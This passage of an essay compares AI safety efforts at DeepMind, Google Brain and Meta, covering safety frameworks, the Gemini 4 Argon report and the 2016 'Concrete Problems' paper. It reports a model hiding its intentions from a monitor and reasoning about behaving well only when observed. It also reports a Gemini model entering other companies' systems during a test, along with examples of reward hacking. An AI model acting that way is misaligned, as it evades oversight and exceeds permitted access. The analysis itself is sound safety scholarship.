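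Eleven months later, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the stealth level. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has seven pages on cyberattacks and at least thirty on loss of control. It also includes a new assessment of how far AI is automating research at Google DeepMind. Google found that AI was taking over some parts of the research process, but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole.

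According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often hide its intentions from a monitor when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. In one passage it decided not to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into working software, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", a reason that might not apply if it thought nobody was looking.

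thezvi welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating. Some scores came with no way to tell what they meant, and Google seemed to choose whichever older model made Argon look better in a comparison. He also noted that companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. This works if the people in charge take safety seriously and fails completely if they only want to appear to. He thought the decisions of the three leading companies had been reasonable so far, but that none of them would commit to anything.

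### From one team to the whole company

By July 2026 the work on the framework had spread from the safety team to many others across Google. Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with keeping the company aware of severe risks and getting it to start on safeguards long before it needed them. Their example is the interpretability group's probes. Adding these to Gemini required changes to many parts of the system that runs it, which the team could hardly have made without engineers elsewhere in the company.

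This work is good evidence that Google was committing resources to safety, since engineers who connect a probe to Gemini can't spend that time making it faster. It is weaker evidence of Google's motives. Much of the work concerns misuse, and a company that sells Gemini to banks and hospitals has ordinary business reasons to keep criminals from exploiting it. Since 2025, Google has also had legal reasons.

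Safety work with little value to customers or regulators is a better test of conviction. Google's security teams have helped the safety team build monitors for the AI agents that Google uses internally. Customers don't see these monitors, but Google also has an obvious interest in stopping an agent from damaging its code. Budgets would be better evidence than job titles, especially if they showed what happened to such work when it competed with a product launch.

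### Late documents and a test that went wrong

Google clearly put the product first on one occasion, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, while promoting it as its most capable model. Critics complained that this broke promises the company had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April.

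Labeling the model "experimental" made little difference to the members of the public already using it. Late documentation is less serious than late testing, but only dated test results would show whether Google had finished its checks before the launch. Either way, the promises weren't strong enough to make Google delay the release or finish a short document in time.

Google published the Gemini 3 Pro report in the month it launched the model, but in July 2026 Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed no other report of its kind. Argon reached its first outside users on 30 September, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so Google's publishing on time will be weaker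 evidence of its intentions from now on.

In May 2026 a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test by an outside organisation. The framework does not clearly cover this kind of incident. Google defines its cyber threshold by how much a model helps human attackers, and no human attacker was involved. The stealth threshold concerns escape from human control, but a model incapable of that could still break into the wrong computer by mistake.

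The framework also lets Google give a model to a small number of trusted testers without the full assessment, if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. Having few users is much less reassuring for an agent that can reach other people's computers than for a chatbot. Under version 3.1, Google may revise its safeguards and safety cases after an incident, but it doesn't promise to publish the revisions. Publishing the rules for outside testing from before and after an incident would show whether the company had learned from it.

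### A standards body

Google DeepMind admits in the framework that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Level 4 security is the clearest example. It is expensive, and protecting Gemini this way achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a competitor.

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US government standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. It would address this problem by setting common rules, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones and no company could excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to a rival's.

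FINRA is also a reason for doubt. It is a private organisation that brokers pay for and a government regulator oversees. An AI version, even inside the government, would need experts who understand the newest models, and most of them work for the companies it would supervise. These experts might write rules that those companies already meet. Strict requirements could also protect Google from competition, because Google can afford a 217-page safety report and a start-up may not be able to. An American body would have no authority over Chinese developers, which would leave part of the original problem unsolved.

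None of this shows that Hassabis was insincere, since a proposal can be good for both the public and Google. If Google, which refused DeepMind an independent board, supported a body with the power to delay a Gemini launch, that would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

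## Comparison with Google Brain and Meta

From 2014 to 2023 Google owned two large AI laboratories. DeepMind had old links to the Singularity Institute, founders who talked about superintelligence and, from 2016, an AGI safety team. Google Brain also used Google's money and computers, but Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng had started it in 2011 to find out what large neural networks could do. If Google's priorities were enough to explain DeepMind's safety work, Brain should have ended up doing similar work.

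In 2015 Ng, one of Brain's founders, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Fortune (2024) listed him among the research leaders who criticise the AI safety community. But he had left Brain before he made the remark, and the founders who stayed, Dean and Corrado, said much less about AGI in public.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Brain's main contribution to AGI safety was the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident, meaning harm its designers didn't intend. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They published it barely two weeks after DeepMind announced its work with Oxford on interrupting AI systems, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore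 Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*.

They illustrated each problem with a robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that's quicker than going round it.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody dropped, and nobody has time to answer a question about every object.
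- **Safe exploration:** it should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when designers know what they want but can't check often enough that they are getting it. Exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even when the objective is right, because of how the robot learns.

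The discussion of side effects shows how hard these problems are. A designer could penalise the robot for any change to the room since the start, but that would give it a reason to stop other people from moving the chairs. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard measure, in bits, of how precisely an agent controls what happens next. But a choice between pressing a button and leaving it alone counts as only log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if the button cuts off the power to a million homes.

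In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei explained why he wrote the paper. He had known the AI safety community's work for a while but found it too abstract to act on. He had built speech recognition systems and noticed that one trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be excellent for Americans but terrible for someone with a British or Indian accent, with no warning to the user that it was failing. He wanted problems that researchers could already test on such systems and that would still matter for an AGI.

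This approach also suited the audience, because many AI researchers in 2016 didn't want to hear about the distant future. Conn (2016) said in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* that she had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he described most earlier discussion of AI safety as "very hypothetical and speculative".

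### Who wrote it, and where they went

Several of the six had links to rationalists or effective altruists. Christiano's were the strongest, since he had written a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013 and had a grant from the Future of Life Institute for this work. Amodei had described his own charitable giving in a guest post for GiveWell in 2010, and Steinhardt had written on LessWrong. Olah had received $100,000 as a Thiel Fellow, as he recalls in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. DeepMind's first investor set up that fellowship, though it isn't an EA connection. Much less is public about any such ties Schulman and Mané had.

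In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues thanked Toby Ord of FHI, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell whom Fortune (2025) describes as closely associated with effective altruism. (Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela.) They also thanked Legg, Orseau and Krakovna at DeepMind and two of Brain's founders, Corrado and Dean. So when Brain did produce work on AGI safety, it came from people with much the same contacts as DeepMind had, and DeepMind's own safety researchers had commented on it.

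Amodei left for OpenAI in July 2016, about a month after the paper came out. Schulman was already there, Christiano soon joined full time, and Olah followed in 2018. At OpenAI, Amodei found an example of reward hacking in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Amodei later helped found Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) lists Olah among its co-founders.

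There is little evidence that Google drove them away. Amodei told Wiblin that he moved because OpenAI had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside other AI research. He and his co-authors thanked Brain for encouraging them to publish. Google apparently didn't object to their interest in AGI safety, but it didn't build a team around them either, or at least not one known outside the company.

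Others at Brain continued to do research that safety teams could use. Olah had helped create the DeepDream images there, according to 80,000 Hours, as part of his effort to see what happens inside neural networks. Interpretability later became a large part of the work at DeepMind and Anthropic. Ian Goodfellow led a team that studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, for instance in each pixel of a photograph, so that a classifier gives a completely different answer. Catherine Olsson, an engineer on that team, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming*, that real systems were unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but that it was a useful toy problem for getting machines to learn the concepts people intended.

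Olsson, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Brain, said that Brain did basic research on anything machine learning could be useful for, including translation, and focused somewhat less on general intelligence than DeepMind and OpenAI did. By April 2019 she had left Brain too. Levine (2019) announced in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* that she had joined Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI.

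Google's managers were not pressing for this work. John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, said in 2017 that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse" (Huddleston, 2017, *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*). He called the leap from present systems to superhuman ones "borderline irresponsible" and said AI was less general than a four-year-old child. Legg still took the prospect seriously in 2025, when he said AGI "can and should be regulated" (Axios, 2025, *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*).

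### Google's work on fairness

In 2015 Google's photo software labelled a picture of a black person as a gorilla. Amodei, who had worked at Google, used this as an example of distributional shift, because most of the people in the training photos were white. He wanted to know how a system could recognise when an input was unlike its training data. But the product was already in use, and its label had insulted the person in the photograph. Other researchers asked which groups of people were getting the wrong answers.

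Moritz Hardt of Google Brain and two academics proposed a way to measure one form of unfairness in 2016. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and each of two groups contains 100 applicants who would repay. If the model approves 90 of them in one group and 60 in the other, it fails their test, which requires that

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

The bank may have got exactly the accurate and profitable model it asked for, with no errors in training and no loopholes exploited. The five problems in "Concrete Problems" therefore don't fully cover this kind of harm. The paper lists fairness separately and describes research on it as urgent.

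Fairness research deals with harms that have already happened to identifiable people, who can complain and sometimes sue, while AGI safety research tries to prevent a much larger harm that may never occur. Someone who thinks AGI is far away can reasonably put fairness first, so Brain's lack of an AGI safety team doesn't mean its staff cared less about the consequences of their work.

Fairness researchers also had difficulty influencing Google. Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

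### Meta under LeCun

In December 2013 Facebook, now Meta, hired the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun to start its AI laboratory. LeCun has rejected the existential-risk argument for years. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people the urge to dominate one another, and that an AI wouldn't have that urge unless somebody built it in.

Stuart Russell replied that a robot needs no such urge to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch your coffee once it's off. LeCun thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The two agreed that safeguards were necessary but disagreed about how easily designers would get them right. Orseau and Armstrong needed strict conditions for safe interruptibility, which suggests that getting safeguards right isn't easy.

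Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, sided with LeCun. Huddleston reports that in 2017 Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible. Yet Meta joined the Seoul pledge to publish rules for severe risks, and it released its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. That timing is hard to explain without outside pressure, although Meta may also have wanted to look responsible to customers.

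Meta replaced those rules in April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company said it had added a section on loss of control, alongside those on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It attributed the changes to more capable models, but any of three other developments could also have prompted the new section. LeCun had left at the end of 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January, covers models that escape their developer's control. Meta also had a new ambition, described in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone".

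The rules do lead to some testing. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta applied its safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta judged that the risk with safeguards was "moderate or lower" and released the model. The report lists a team responsible for "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment" among its authors, so by July 2026 Meta had staff whose job included alignment.

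### Three laboratories side by side

| Laboratory | Founders' stated view of AGI risk | First dedicated AGI safety team | First frontier-risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century in 2011 | 2016 | May 2024, as Google DeepMind |
| Google Brain | Ng dismissed it; no clear early statement from Dean or Corrado | None known before the merger | None before the merger |
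| Meta | LeCun rejected the argument | Date unknown; a team covering alignment existed by July 2026 | February 2025 |

We can infer almost nothing from Brain's lack of a framework, because Brain no longer existed when companies began to write them. Alba and Love (2023) report in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google merged the two laboratories in April 2023 to speed up its work and avoid falling behind. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind five months later.

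Brain's lack of a similar team is more informative, because Brain had seven years after "Concrete Problems" to form one. It had the money and, at first, two of the people best qualified to lead such a team. This is good reason to think Google's priorities alone didn't produce DeepMind's team. Most obviously, Brain lacked a founder like Legg who wanted the work done and could hire people to do it.

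Google may also have thought one such team was enough. If DeepMind was already studying AGI safety, Brain had less reason to start, and its lack of a team would be weak evidence of what Google would have done without DeepMind. Giannandrea's remarks make this less likely, but he didn't speak for everyone at Google.

DeepMind's mission could also explain the difference. Amodei told Wiblin that DeepMind and OpenAI stood out from other institutions for their research agenda, and that both had safety teams. A laboratory that expects to build AGI has a practical reason to study its dangers, regardless of whom its founders know, while one that is improving translation can leave the subject for later. But Vicarious shared DeepMind's ambition and never became known for safety research, though it was also much smaller and may not have been able to afford it.

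Three laboratories are too few to separate these explanations. From the start, DeepMind had founders who worried about AI's dangers, contacts among rationalists and a focus on AGI, while Brain and Meta's laboratory began with none of these. A better test would be a well-funded laboratory that wanted to build AGI but whose founders had never met anyone from rationalist circles, though one would have been hard to find by 2016.

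Meta published a safety framework without having founders who feared AGI. Rationalists and effective altruists may still have been necessary, because the idea of such frameworks came partly from METR and Anthropic and reached Meta through governments. DeepMind had a safety team for eight years before Google DeepMind published its framework, whereas Meta published its framework before any alignment team there was widely known. Outside pressure may be better at getting companies to publish frameworks than at getting them to start research early, though that conclusion could change depending on when Meta formed its first alignment team.

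Researchers also carry ideas from one company to another. Geoffrey Irving worked at Brain and OpenAI before he led safety research at DeepMind. Researchers outside safety move too. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind most language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic two days later, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The comparison between DeepMind and Brain is probably most reliable for the years just after 2016, when they shared an owner but still had separate staff and leaders.
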